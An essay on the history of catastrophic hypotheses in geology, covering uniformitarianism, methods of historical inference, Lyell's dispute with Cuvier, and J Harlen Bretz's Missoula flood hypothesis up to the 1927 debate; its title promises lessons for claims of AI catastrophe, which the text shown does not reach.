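# Catastrophic hypotheses in geology that were rejected and later accepted, and what they imply for claims of AI catastrophe

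## What uniformitarianism means and how a hypothesis about the past is tested

In geology, a catastrophic hypothesis is a claim that a sudden event far larger than any on record produced a feature of the Earth or the history of life. Geologists resisted several such claims, some for decades, before accepting them. The best known concern the Missoula floods, which swept across what is now Washington state during the last ice age, and the asteroid that struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous, about 66 million years ago. Geologists also resisted other catastrophic hypotheses and never accepted them.

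Geologists wrongly rejected several catastrophic hypotheses, which might seem like a reason to take seriously the warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an unprecedented catastrophe. The strength of that reason depends on why the geologists rejected those hypotheses and what changed their minds. Understanding this requires some knowledge of how people infer events that nobody saw.

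Geologists explain the past by kinds of cause that people can observe today, without assuming that those causes always had the same strength. This method is called actualism, where "actual" means "present-day", as it does in French. For example, someone who has watched waves push wet sand into ripples at the edge of a lake would guess that shallow water once moved over a sandstone slab with rows of small parallel ridges, even if the nearest lake is now a hundred kilometres away. Dresow (2023), in *Actualism and Uniformitarianism*, traces the word to the continental European phrase *causes actuelles* and credits the phrase to the Swiss geologist Jean-André de Luc. Frodeman (1995), in *Geological reasoning*, likens a geologist at an outcrop to a physician with a set of symptoms or a detective with a circumstantial case, who must judge which details matter before drawing any conclusion from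 them.

### Uniformitarianism and catastrophism

Uniformitarianism is a broader and less precise idea than actualism. The Cambridge scholar William Whewell coined the word in 1832, in an anonymous review of the second volume of Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology*. He asked whether past changes to the Earth had on average been uniform in intensity, or whether violent epochs had interrupted long periods of calm. He called geologists who gave the first answer Uniformitarians and their opponents Catastrophists. Catastrophism is the view that events much more violent than any now observed shaped parts of the geological record.

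Lyell accepted isolated catastrophes such as great earthquakes, as Romano (2015) points out in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*. He opposed the idea that short, global convulsions were mainly responsible for building mountains and carving the land. One enormous flood therefore doesn't refute uniformitarianism in Whewell's original sense. Yet Romano also lists the Missoula floods and the end-Cretaceous impact among the evidence that "definitively falsified" uniformity of rate. These statements are compatible because the word "uniformitarianism" has come to cover several different claims. Romano calls the result "semantic chaos", while *Uniformitarianism Re-Examined, or the Present is the Key to the Past* (2023) attributes the disputes to real disagreements about substance. Either way, the statement that a discovery overthrew uniformitarianism is ambiguous unless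 it specifies which claim was overthrown.

In 1965 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould drew the most widely used distinction between the meanings of uniformitarianism. Methodological uniformitarianism is the working assumption that the laws of nature were the same in the past as they are now. Substantive uniformitarianism is the testable claim that geological processes have always run at about their present rates and intensities. Gould thought the substantive claim was false, and also harmful because geologists who took it for granted would not formulate alternatives when the evidence called for them.

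In his 1987 book *Time's Arrow, Time's Cycle*, Gould adopted a finer division that the historian Martin Rudwick had made in 1972. It separates four kinds of uniformity in Lyell's work.

| Uniformity | Claim | Example | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of law | Nature's laws hold at all times and places | Gravity drew Cretaceous rivers downhill just as it draws rivers now | Every geologist assumes it |
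| Of process | Causes now at work also made the old rocks | Waves rippled ancient sand as they ripple a beach today | Often true, but the early Earth had no wind-blown silt deposits of the present kind |
| Of rate | Change has always been slow and gradual | A river cut its valley at about the pace at which it now erodes | False as a general rule |
| Of state | The Earth's general condition follows no direction | Life shows no progressive development | Lyell himself gave it up for living things in his tenth edition |

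Gould called uniformity of law "methodological uniformitarianism" and uniformity of rate "substantive uniformitarianism." He treated uniformity of process as roughly the same as actualism.

### Why constant laws allow catastrophes

Constant physical laws do not guarantee constant rates, though Lyell tended to argue as if they did. A lake might drain through a small outlet stream over a thousand years. If the same water were held back by a wall of ice and the wall failed, the lake could empty in a week. Geologists call a flood released when a natural dam, often of ice, gives way an outburst flood. Gravity and friction act on the water by the same laws in both cases, but the average flow is about 52,000 times as great in the second.

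In an 1869 address to the Geological Society of London, quoted in *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow, 2026), the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley used a clock to illustrate how uniform processes can produce catastrophes. A clock is a model of uniform action, he said, but its striking is "essentially a catastrophe". A clockmaker could arrange for the hammer to set off a barrel of gunpowder or release a deluge, at irregular intervals and with different force each time, and every blow would still result from the steady working of the mechanism. Huxley imagined two schools of clock theorists, one studying the hammer and the other the pendulum.

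Some of Lyell's colleagues had seen this much earlier. The geologist Adam Sedgwick objected in 1831 that Lyell had confused the fixed laws of matter with the changeable results of their combinations. Roderick Murchison, a friend of Lyell's, agreed that the laws were constant and that geologists could reason from the present to the past, but he still held that causes much more intense than those acting now had acted at intervals.

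The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson later drew the same distinction in *Historical Science* (1963), calling the unchanging properties of matter and energy "immanent" and the arrangement of things at a given moment the "configuration" of the universe. Gravity is immanent, and the ice dam is part of the configuration. Since past configurations often differed from the present one, processes governed by the same laws must have run at different rates and scales. Simpson thought this was plainly true of volcanism and glaciation.

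Simpson also wrote that no philosophical principle ruled out a series of natural worldwide catastrophes as the main force in Earth history, but he found the idea "completely incredible" because it contradicted what geologists knew. This was seventeen years before the discovery that made an asteroid impact a serious explanation for the end-Cretaceous extinction. One impact doesn't show that catastrophes dominate Earth history, so Simpson was not simply wrong. His case shows that a geologist could have the logic right and still expect few catastrophes on the evidence available at the time, so not every rejection can be blamed on confused philosophy.

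### Whether the principle does any work

If methodological uniformitarianism means only that the laws of nature don't change, geology doesn't seem to need a name for it, since a chemist who repeats last year's experiment assumes the same thing. Gould drew this conclusion himself. According to Romano, he thought that geologists no longer needed to take "special pains to affirm the scientific nature of our discipline". The philosopher Nelson Goodman went further in 1967 and called the thesis that some laws hold for all time "an empty truism". According to Dresow, Goodman thought the whole principle was just a preference for the simplest theory, other things being equal.

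Simpson would have objected to the word "empty". Nobody can prove that the law of gravity hasn't changed, so its constancy is a real assumption. He kept it because nothing in the known past contradicts it and because no rational reconstruction of the past could start without it. That seems a fair answer to Goodman, but it doesn't answer Gould's complaint, since every science makes the same assumption.

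A better reply is that Gould identified the wrong principle. Dresow, following the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, argues that working geologists used "methodological uniformitarianism" or "actualism" to mean the practice of going to places where they could watch geological processes and comparing the effects with the remains of the past. The constancy of natural law justifies this comparison, but a person could accept constant laws without ever making it, and spend a career in the laboratory or theorising at a desk.

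Page (2021), in *The Role of Historical Science in Methodological Actualism*, argues that geologists also often use reconstructions of the past to test whether a process that looks stable today really is. Her examples include the Atlantic overturning circulation, a major system of ocean currents. Reconstructions of its past behaviour have led researchers to suspect that it is unstable, a possibility that a few decades of observation might never have revealed.

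Dresow and Page seem right about how geologists work, but their account also exposes a weakness in the traditional method. That method starts from what people can observe, so it works worst for events too rare or too large for anyone to have observed. Sedgwick complained that Lyell's theory limited "the riches of the kingdoms of nature by the poverty of our own knowledge". An advocate of a catastrophic hypothesis can address this weakness by scaling up a smaller present-day example of the same cause, or by relying on physics good enough to do without an example. If the advocate has neither, a critic can fairly ask what the proposed cause is supposed to be.

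### How geologists compare rival histories

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that geologists test claims about the past by taking several incompatible explanations of the same traces and looking for a further trace that will separate them. In an experiment, by contrast, a scientist takes one hypothesis, creates the conditions in which it predicts a result, and then varies everything else to catch misleading successes and failures. Cleland is responding to scientists who doubt that historical claims are science, because the past cannot be rerun. She quotes Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, who wrote that historical hypotheses can never be tested by experiment and "so they are unscientific".

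A discriminating trace, which Cleland calls a "smoking gun", is a physical remnant that is much more likely if one hypothesis is true than if its rivals are. She expects such traces to exist because past events tend to leave far more evidence than anyone needs to infer them, an argument she takes from the philosopher David Lewis. When a baseball breaks a window, for example, it scatters glass everywhere, and a handful of the pieces is enough to establish what happened. Preventing the breakage would have been easy, but removing every sign of it afterwards is very hard because each shard has to be cleaned up separately. The argument gives reason to expect only that traces exist, and they may be too small or too scattered for any human being to interpret.

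In 1890, well before Cleland's account, the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin advised scientists to consider several explanations at once, a method he called multiple working hypotheses. He worried that a scientist with a single theory grows fond of it and starts to notice mainly the facts that suit it. Working out every plausible explanation together makes it easier not to favor one. Chamberlin also warned that the truth may combine several explanations. He thought, for example, that old river valleys, scouring by glaciers and bending of the crust had all helped form the basins of the North American Great Lakes. Cleland's competing hypotheses exclude one another, while Chamberlin's can be true together, which matters whenever two candidate causes were both at work.

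Another test is what Whewell called consilience, in which a hypothesis framed to explain one class of facts also explains a quite different class. His favourite example was Newton's theory of gravitation, which explained the motions of the planets and then, without adjustment, the slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

Continental drift shows how the tests work together. In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had moved apart, which would explain why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and why similar rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. The rival theory held that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled and that its crust moved only up and down. Drift explained more of the facts with a single idea, but Wegener knew of no force that could push a continent sideways, and most geologists did not accept his hypothesis.

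In 1960 the Princeton geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Researchers then found symmetrical bands of alternating magnetism in the rock on either side of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so sea floor that forms at the ridge and moves off in both directions should carry matching stripes. There would be no reason to expect them if the crust moved only vertically. Cleland considers the stripes the smoking gun for sea-floor spreading. She adds that such a trace favours a hypothesis only over the rivals proposed so far, and that somebody may later think of a better explanation.

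### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Probability theory has an exact rule for this kind of comparison. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

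Suppose a geologist is studying a dry valley full of gravel, which either an outburst flood or an ordinary river might have left. (The numbers here are invented.) Based on her experience of other valleys, she gives the flood a 1 in 100 chance, or prior odds of 1 to 99. She then finds huge ripples in the gravel, of a kind that occurs in 80 percent of valleys that have had such a flood and in 2 percent of those that haven't. The likelihood ratio is 80/2, or 40, so the posterior odds are 40 to 99, a probability of about 29 percent. The flood is still less likely than not, even though the evidence was strong. If she now finds a different kind of trace with a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds rise to 800 to 99, a probability of about 89 percent.

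She can multiply the ratios like this only if the traces are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that the presence of one doesn't make the other more likely. A second set of ripples a little further down the same valley adds almost no further evidence. Consilience impresses people largely because evidence from different classes of fact is less likely to share a single source of error.

The same arithmetic applies when a trace is missing. If floods leave ripples that survive in only 30 percent of cases, and rivers never make them, then failing to find ripples gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which lowers the odds of a flood only slightly. Geologists reasoned in roughly this way about the end-Cretaceous impact before they found a crater. Cleland reports that they would not have counted failure to find one heavily against the hypothesis, since the Earth's active crust could well have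 destroyed the crater.

Many apparent disputes about evidence are really disputes about prior odds. A critic who starts the flood at 1 in 10,000 needs a likelihood ratio about a hundred times as large as the geologist in the example does to reach the same final odds. Substantive uniformitarianism, held as a dogma, amounts to setting the prior odds of any sudden, huge event at zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. Bayes' rule does not determine which prior odds are fair. One candidate is the base rate, the share of hypotheses of a given kind that prove true, but rejected hypotheses are hard to count.

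### Three meanings of vindication

A catastrophic hypothesis usually combines three claims, that an event happened, that a particular cause produced it, and that particular consequences followed. When people say such a hypothesis was vindicated, meaning that evidence led scientists to accept it after it had been rejected, they may be referring to any of the three.

Wegener was right that the continents had moved but wrong about the cause. His critics correctly objected that the forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak to move a continent. Cleland writes that sea-floor spreading was not widely accepted until the theory of plate tectonics supplied a mechanism.

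Unusual concentrations of the metal iridium, together with quartz grains deformed by a violent shock, convinced most geologists that a large asteroid had struck at the end of the Cretaceous. Many palaeontologists still doubted that the impact explained the extinction. Their position was coherent, because the rocks would contain the same quartz if an asteroid had fallen but a disease had killed the dinosaurs. They also could not tell from the fossil evidence of the time whether the deaths had occurred within a few years or over 10,000 or even 500,000 years. Many of the doubters changed their minds only after the palaeontologist Peter Ward studied the much richer fossil record of the ammonites, an extinct group of shelled sea animals, and found that they had died out rapidly and worldwide.

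## Lyell's campaign against Cuvier's catastrophism and how far it succeeded

Ward's ammonites helped to settle how quickly one group of animals had died out. Naturalists had argued about the speed of extinctions ever since they accepted that extinction happened, and the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) did much to persuade them that it did. Many people in his time thought extinction impossible because they believed a wise God would not let his creatures die out. Cuvier, who held the chair of comparative anatomy at the natural history museum in Paris, compared skeletons in detail. He found that Indian and African elephants were separate species and that the fossil bones of mammoths and mastodons belonged to neither. He concluded that many fossil animals were extinct. O'Hara, in *A Brief History of Geology*, credits him with the first report of an extinction.

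### Cuvier's revolutions

Cuvier and his colleague Alexandre Brongniart studied the rocks of the Paris basin layer by layer. They found beds of sea shells alternating with beds of freshwater shells, and the fossils often changed sharply from one bed to the next. Cuvier inferred that the sea had repeatedly flooded the land and withdrawn, and that several of these "revolutions" had wiped out species. He set out the theory for general readers in the *Discours préliminaire*, the preface to his 1812 work on fossil bones.

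The Paris rocks were good evidence that the changes had happened, but much weaker evidence that they had been sudden. A sharp boundary between two beds may record a sudden event or a long interval in which no sediment settled and the animals changed slowly. Cuvier based his case for suddenness partly on mammoth carcasses from the Siberian ice, some with skin and flesh intact. The carcasses would have rotted if they had not frozen at once, and he thought mammoths could not have lived in such cold, so he concluded that the cold had come suddenly. The assumption that they could not have lived in the cold is doubtful, because mammoths had woolly coats.

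Cuvier also argued by elimination. He considered the processes now at work too weak to have caused the revolutions, and he ruled out hunting as a cause of extinction because he knew of no convincing human fossils from the same deposits. His argument against hunting looks weaker today. O'Hara notes that researchers still debate whether hunting or climate change killed the woolly mammoth.

O'Hara finds no sign in the *Discours* that Cuvier took the Bible literally. Genesis describes one flood, which every kind of animal survived, while Cuvier proposed several revolutions and listed animals that had not survived them. Cuvier and his followers are still often described as defenders of Genesis. *Charles Lyell*, a university teaching page, equates catastrophism with the belief that Noah's Flood and similar events shaped the Earth in the few thousand years since the Creation. This description has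 some basis, since Cuvier dated the latest revolution to about 6,000 years ago and connected it with surface deposits that his contemporaries associated with the biblical flood.

Some British geologists did make the connection to scripture. William Buckland, who taught Lyell at Oxford, argued in 1823 that the "diluvium", the loose surface deposits of the English Midlands, was a relic of the biblical flood. Chancellor, in *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology*, says very few geologists still accepted this by 1830. But the broader idea of a recent, violent flood was a serious one. Dresow (2024), in *Alien versus Amphibian*, points out that it was meant to explain widespread deposits that had no connection with any river or stream.

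In the 1840s geologists reinterpreted the diluvium as the work of glaciers. Buckland had been right that ordinary rivers could not explain the deposits, but wrong to attribute them to a flood. Glaciers could still be observed in the Alps, but they had once acted on a larger scale than anyone had seen.

### What Lyell claimed

Charles Lyell wrote to Murchison from Naples on 15 January 1829 that his planned book would rest on two principles. The first was that no causes had ever acted on the Earth except those acting now. The second was that "they never acted with different degrees of energy from that which they now exert." The first is a strict form of actualism, and most geologists could accept something close to it. The second is substantive uniformitarianism, and it set Lyell against nearly all of them. In the *Principles of Geology*, published in three volumes between 1830 and 1833, he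 applied the second principle to worldwide averages, so individual earthquakes could still be unusually severe.

Lyell had to show that present causes were both real and sufficient, a test he took from Newton. He described rivers, tides, volcanoes and earthquakes in the first volume and living things in the second, and used them in the third to explain the rocks. His favourite example was the Temple of Serapis near Naples, actually a Roman market, where three columns still stood, about 12 metres high according to Chancellor. The lowest 4 metres were smooth, but marine molluscs had bored holes in the next 3 metres. The ground must have sunk until the sea reached the top of the holes, with volcanic debris protecting the lower part of the columns, and then risen again. All this had happened within about sixteen centuries, and gently enough to leave the columns upright. Lyell reasoned that if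 ordinary movements could do that much since Roman times, they could raise mountains over millions of years.

The reasoning worked well where the present supplied a good example, but it could mislead Lyell where he knew of none. Linnaeus and others had reported that land around the Baltic was rising from the sea. Lyell thought earthquakes caused such movements and knew of none there, so he mocked the reports, treating his ignorance of a mechanism as evidence against the effect. A few years later he saw the evidence and had to admit he was wrong. The land is rising because it is still recovering from the weight of the ice sheets, a cause his scheme did not include.

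Lyell also denied that life had progressed over time and predicted that mammals would turn up in older and older rocks. Chancellor traces this to a worry, recorded in Lyell's private notebooks, that a progression from fish to mammals would suggest that humans had evolved. Lyell accepted progression only after what *Charles Lyell and the uniformity principle* (2020) calls "a painful process", which began in the mid-1850s.

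### How Lyell portrayed his opponents

Lyell opened the *Principles* with a history of geology, which he described as a "constant and violent struggle between new opinions and ancient doctrines". By his account, early peoples regarded eclipses, earthquakes and floods as prodigies outside the regular course of nature, then slowly learned that these events followed fixed laws. A reader could easily conclude that a geologist who still believed in enormous convulsions was at an earlier stage of that progress.

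Lyell supported the history with an argument about time. Someone who read a great nation's annals believing that two thousand years of events had taken place in one hundred would think that armies assembled only to be destroyed and cities rose only to fall into ruin. Likewise, a geologist who allowed too little time for the Earth's history would see violence where there had been only slow change. Lyell added that people live on land, where they mostly see rock wearing away, and cannot watch new layers forming under the sea. As Dresow recounts, he suggested that an amphibious being would make a better geologist.

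These are real biases, and the argument about time is strong against anyone who thinks the Earth is six thousand years old. Lyell had such people in mind. In January 1829 he told his sister that a publisher had paid 500 guineas for a popular book by Andrew Ure which would "prove the Hebrew cosmogony", and boasted that he had "a rod for the fanatics". He knew that the leading catastrophists held quite different views. In June he wrote to another correspondent that Buckland and his ally William Conybeare accepted "three universal deluges, and many catastrophes", whereas Genesis describes only one deluge. Chancellor writes that in the *Principles* Lyell nevertheless "pulls off the trick" of linking catastrophist geology with the scriptural kind.

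Lyell's own system also had a religious element. *Charles Lyell and the "Author of Nature"* (2026), a notice on the philosophy blog Extinct, reports on a paper by Bogdana Stamenković Jajčević about the role of a divine author of nature in his uniformitarianism.

Fair or not, the portrait was useful to a young discipline. Bonney writes in *Charles Lyell and Modern Geology* that geology was "only beginning to rank as a science". None of the leading British geologists whom O'Hara lists had trained in it. Buckland, Conybeare and Sedgwick had studied theology, Murchison had been a soldier and William Smith was a surveyor. A rule about which causes geologists could invoke gave the field a standard of competence that did not depend on a degree, and books like Ure's plainly failed it. The portrait also helped Lyell personally. He told Murchison that he needed "a respectable sum" for the book, and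 according to Chancellor, he wanted educated readers to see him as the gentleman expert uniquely qualified to explain geology.

But a rule against invoking miracles would have been enough to exclude Ure. The further rule, that causes never varied in strength, would also have excluded Buckland and Sedgwick, who belonged to the new profession as much as Lyell did. This partly explains why they objected to the second rule.

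### The replies of Sedgwick and Murchison

Sedgwick made his objection about fixed laws and their changeable results in 1831, as president of the Geological Society of London, using an example from chemistry. He said Lyell's theory assumed that "in the laboratory of nature" no elements had ever combined except in ways that people had already seen. Someone who had seen saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal only in separate jars might make the same assumption, and would not expect a mixture of them to be explosive.

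This is a sound objection to Lyell's principle, but showing that the laws of nature allow catastrophes doesn't establish that any particular one happened. Sedgwick admired the French geologist Élie de Beaumont, who held that whole mountain chains had risen suddenly. Geologists now think they take millions of years to rise, so Sedgwick was wrong in this case.

Murchison, who had received the letter from Naples, replied in his 1854 book *Siluria*. He accepted Lyell's claim that the laws of nature had stayed constant, but not that geological forces had always acted with the same intensity. Geologists who agreed with Murchison could cite crumpled strata lying next to flat ones. Lyell always answered that a weak force acting for long enough would produce the same result.

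Geologists could not use crumpled strata to decide between Lyell and Cuvier, because the strata show how far the rock moved but give little indication of how fast. In the terms of the last section, the likelihood ratio was close to one. Huxley later made a similar point when he described catastrophists as drawing on a nearly unlimited bank of force and uniformitarians on a practically unlimited bank of time. Neither side had evidence of speed or intensity, such as a mineral that forms only under a violent shock.

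### Whether there was ever a uniformitarian consensus

In *Time's Arrow, Time's Cycle*, Gould argued that Lyell had nonetheless won. Lyell used the word "uniformity" both for methods that all scientists accept and for his doubtful claims about rates, so anyone who accepted the methods seemed bound to accept the claims. Gould called this "perhaps the neatest trick of rhetoric" in the history of science, judged by its success. In his account, the confusion lasted into the twentieth century and made geologists unwilling to consider catastrophes. Many geologists tell a similar story. Rampino's *Reexamining Lyell's Laws*, for example, presents the growing evidence for periodic catastrophes as a challenge to "long-standing dogmas within geology".

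In the first part of *Lyell, interrupted*, Dresow disputes both the claim that Lyell tricked his readers and the claim that he won. Sedgwick, Murchison and at least one reviewer of the time were not fooled. The reviewer gave the principle of present causes his "unqualified acceptance" but denied that those causes had always been equally strong. Whewell implied in his 1832 review that hardly any other geologist shared Lyell's view that the Earth's history has no direction.

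Later evidence also suggests that Lyell's victory was incomplete. According to a review of the book *Vanished* in the London Review of Books, the division between catastrophists and uniformitarians had hardened by the mid-nineteenth century. Yet in his 1869 address, *Geological Reform*, Huxley reported that catastrophism still had many adherents, including "some of the most honoured members" of the Geological Society, and he saw no necessary conflict between the two schools. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess, the leading theorist of the next generation, allowed for massive floods and large movements of the crust.

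Dresow's case is strongest for the United States:

- In 1895 William Morris Davis, a pioneer in the study of landforms, wrote that uniformitarianism, "reasonably understood", did not limit past processes to present rates.
- Chamberlin, whose method of multiple working hypotheses appeared in the last section, held that worldwide upheavals of the crust had interrupted long periods of calm. Geologists call this theory periodic diastrophism, and Dresow considers it the dominant idea in American geology after about 1910.
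- In 1917 Joseph Barrell complained that uniformitarians ignored or smoothed out the Earth's "age-long rhythms". He thought that their doctrine supplied only a starting point for research.
- In 1929 Edward Berry, a convinced uniformitarian, published a protest under the title "Shall we return to cataclysmal geology?" and admitted that one protest would hardly shake "such a firmly established tradition". By this he meant Chamberlin's theory.

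Berry's remark is the most telling of these, although people in a minority often exaggerate the power of the majority. The habit of thought he disliked persisted after he objected to it. In 1944 Simpson still wrote that new groups of animals often appeared at "climaxes in earth's history", according to Dresow's *The great heart of nature beats*. Opinion in Britain was also divided. The geologist Arthur Holmes wrote in 1913 that uniformity had been a great advance but was apt to mislead "if applied too dogmatically".

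Historians disagree, however, about Europe. Mott Greene thinks Suess prepared the way for the demise of Lyell's geology, but Celal Şengör calls that claim "entirely untrue". The American geologists Dresow cites are mostly prominent theorists, and a geologist mapping a valley in Ohio may have paid them little attention. Most importantly, the upheavals Chamberlin and Barrell proposed were slow. A geologist could believe in them, reject Lyell's constant rates, and still find it absurd that a flood had carved a landscape in a few days. The weakness of strict uniformitarianism therefore doesn't show that American geologists were open to sudden catastrophes.

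Dresow dates Lyell's return to favour to the 1940s and discusses this "back to Lyell" movement in the second part of his essay, "Long live Lyell and his doctrine of uniformitarianism!" (Extinct, May 2026). He says the revival changed the meaning of "uniformitarianism" to the constancy of natural law, which Lyell's opponents had never denied. If he is right, the revival also helps explain why most geologists of Gould's generation, who entered the field when Lyell's reputation was unusually high, supposed that he had won in the 1830s and remained dominant ever since.

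On this evidence, geologists broadly agreed from the 1830s onwards that they should explain the past by the kinds of cause that operate today. They did not always agree that those causes had acted with the same strength throughout the past, and in the United States in the 1920s only a minority of geologists thought they had. A revived Lyellian orthodoxy may have contributed to the resistance to the asteroid hypothesis in 1980, but it is much less likely to explain why critics rejected the Missoula flood hypothesis in the 1920s.

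## Bretz and the Missoula floods

The Missoula floods crossed the Columbia Plateau of eastern Washington, a sheet of basalt lava that slopes gently south-west. Hills of loess, a wind-blown silt up to 60 metres thick, cover most of the plateau. Between the hills run long strips of bare, broken rock that local people call scabland. In *The Channeled Scablands of the Columbia Plateau*, Bretz (1923) concluded that a flood had washed the silt off about 7,800 square kilometres and cut thousands of channels into the basalt.

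J Harlen Bretz (1882–1981) was a geologist at the University of Chicago. *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker, 2008) dates his curiosity about the plateau to around 1909, when he was teaching science at a high school in Seattle. A new government map showed the Potholes, a huge dry waterfall with no river leading to it, and the geologists at the University of Washington couldn't tell him how it had formed. In 1922 he began taking advanced students to the plateau, and he spent eight summers in a row there.

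### What needed explaining

The Potholes is one of several dry cataracts in the scablands. Another, Dry Falls, is 117 metres high. Lee (2009) estimates in *The Missoula Flood* that the floodwater above its lip was about 80 metres deep.

The water had also filled whole valleys and spilled over the divides, the high ground between valleys, in hundreds of places. An ordinary river does not cross a divide. One spill cut Devils Canyon, 8 kilometres long and 150 metres deep, through a ridge where no river had run before.

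Gravel lay in large rounded mounds, often just downstream of a knob of rock, and some of it was more than 100 metres above the valley floor. Bretz at first thought some of these deposits were the remains of terraces. After more fieldwork he decided they were bars, which are heaps that a river builds on its own bed, and this meant the water had been deeper than the mounds were high. Isolated hills of loess stood among the channels, their upstream ends sharpened like a ship's prow.

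Earlier geologists had proposed that a glacier blocked the Columbia River and forced it across the plateau, where it cut the largest canyon, Grand Coulee. This explained Grand Coulee fairly well, but not why water had entered the plateau by about a dozen routes along more than 240 kilometres of the ice sheet's edge. It also did not explain why the Quincy Basin has four outlets at nearly the same height, since a river that cut them one after another should have left each new outlet lower than the last. Bretz inferred that water had filled the basin and poured out of all four at once.

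Bretz called the event the Spokane Flood. In the last sentence of his 1923 paper he called it a "debacle", the old word for a violent flood, and he admitted that each new tract he examined amazed him.

### The test of 1925

All the water from the scablands had to drain through the valleys of the Snake and Columbia rivers. In 1925 Bretz wrote that if those valleys showed no evidence of a great flood, "then the hypothesis is wrong". The test was less risky than it sounds, because he had said in a footnote two years earlier that he had seen enough of the lower Columbia to be convinced. But he had not yet published the evidence, and some of it was very specific.

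Bretz (1925), in *The Spokane Flood Beyond the Channeled Scablands*, followed the Snake River downstream from Idaho. For about the first 160 kilometres he found ordinary low terraces, and less than half of their gravel was local basalt. Then, near where the largest scabland channel enters the valley, he found a gravel deposit up to 80 metres above the river that was about 99 percent basalt. Gravel settles in sloping layers on the front of a growing bar or delta, and the layers tilt in the direction of the current. These layers tilted up the Snake valley, which indicates that the current flowed upstream. The pebbles also became smaller upstream, and similar gravel ran 6 kilometres up the side valley of the Tucannon River.

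The geologist I. C. Russell had already noticed the Tucannon gravel. He thought that the Snake, overloaded with debris from its headwaters, had pushed some of it up the side valley. But headwater gravel should contain a lot of rock other than basalt, as the terraces farther upstream do, and this gravel contained almost none. Backward-tilting layers of nearly pure basalt gravel are what one would expect if an enormous river had burst in from the scablands and driven the Snake backwards, and they are very hard to explain by the Snake alone.

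Farther downstream, at a narrow gap called Wallula Gateway, Bretz found signs that water had reached 230 metres above the present river. At Portland he mapped a gravel delta covering about 500 square kilometres. In 1929 he reported flood deposits in the Snake valley about 140 kilometres upstream of the nearest scabland channel.

### How much water, and from where

Bretz's colleague D. F. Higgins estimated the flow at Wallula with the Chézy equation, which engineers use for rivers and canals:

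v = C√(RS)

Here v is the speed of the water, S is the slope of its surface, and R is the area of the river's cross-section divided by the length of bed and bank that the water touches. In a wide river, R is close to the average depth. C is a number for the roughness of the channel, which engineers estimate from measured rivers. Speed times cross-sectional area gives the discharge. Higgins got a speed of 10 metres a second and a discharge of nearly 2 million cubic metres a second, or about 160 cubic kilometres a day. For comparison, Bretz (1924), in *The Dalles Type of River Channel*, wrote that the modern Columbia's discharge in a notable flood may exceed a million cubic feet (about 28,000 cubic metres) a second.

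Bretz could think of two sources for so much water. Either the climate had warmed so fast that the ice sheet melted almost at once, or a volcano had erupted beneath the ice, as happens in Iceland. In December 1926 he told the Geological Society of America that his fieldwork pointed to lava under the ice.

In 1910 Joseph Pardee, a geologist at the United States Geological Survey (USGS), had described a better candidate for the flood's source. This was Glacial Lake Missoula, which formed in western Montana when a lobe of the ice sheet dammed a river, and which held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water. Pardee suggested the lake to Bretz in a 1925 letter, but Bretz resisted. He believed that ice had covered the 100 kilometres between the dam and the scablands, that the flood was older than the lake, and that the lake was too small to fill all the channels.

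The last of these worries can be checked by dividing the lake's volume by the flow rate. At Higgins's rate, Lake Missoula could have supplied Wallula for twelve and a half days. Later estimates of the peak flow are much higher. USGS's *The Channeled Scablands of Eastern Washington* gives 9.5 cubic miles an hour for the water leaving the lake. A blog article, A Medley of Potpourri's *Missoula floods* (2020), gives 40 to 60 cubic kilometres an hour. The last column of the table assumes that the flow never fell below the rate shown, so the real times would have been longer.

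| Flow | Cubic km a day | Million cubic metres a second | Shortest time to drain 2,000 cubic km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Columbia in high flood (Bretz) | 2.4 | 0.03 | More than 2 years |
| Flood at Wallula (Higgins, 1925) | 160 | 1.9 | 12.5 days |
| Peak outflow from the lake (USGS) | 950 | 11 | 2.1 days |
| Peak flow, later range (A Medley of Potpourri) | 960 to 1,440 | 11 to 17 | 1.4 to 2.1 days |

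The figures for the lake's outlet and for Wallula can differ because water can pile up behind a narrow gap. According to a USGS web page, as much as 200 cubic miles (about 830 cubic kilometres) of water a day reached Wallula, but less than 40 (about 170) got through. The second figure is so close to Higgins's that it may be derived from it, so it is weak confirmation.

### The meeting of 12 January 1927

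About two weeks after his talk on lava, Bretz presented his case to the Geological Society of Washington at the Cosmos Club in Washington, DC. Most of the audience worked for the USGS, and several had prepared criticisms, five of which Baker reports.

William Alden, Pardee's supervisor, objected that melting ice could not have released so much water so quickly, and that the channels could not all have formed together in a short time. Alden, who had never visited the area, was right about the melting. He was also partly right about the timing, since geologists now think many floods made the scablands over thousands of years.

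James Gilluly supported Alden, using calculations to argue that neither a warmer climate nor a volcano under the ice could have produced the discharge Bretz proposed. This was the best objection of the evening, and Bretz had no good answer because both of his proposed sources were wrong. But Gilluly had refuted only those two sources. A flood could still have come from another one, and the tilted gravel in the Snake valley still needed an explanation.

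Edwin McKnight argued from fieldwork he did in the summers of 1921 and 1922, when he mapped an area near the Columbia where three dry channels end high on a river bluff, roughly 45, 90 and 130 metres above the water. Bretz thought the channels had emptied into a deep flood and gone dry one by one as the water fell. McKnight (1927), in *The Spokane Flood*, proposed that the Columbia had once flowed several kilometres farther west and then shifted east, cutting away the lower ends of the channels. He pointed to an ordinary stream valley nearby that also seemed to end in mid-air and that no brief flood could have made.

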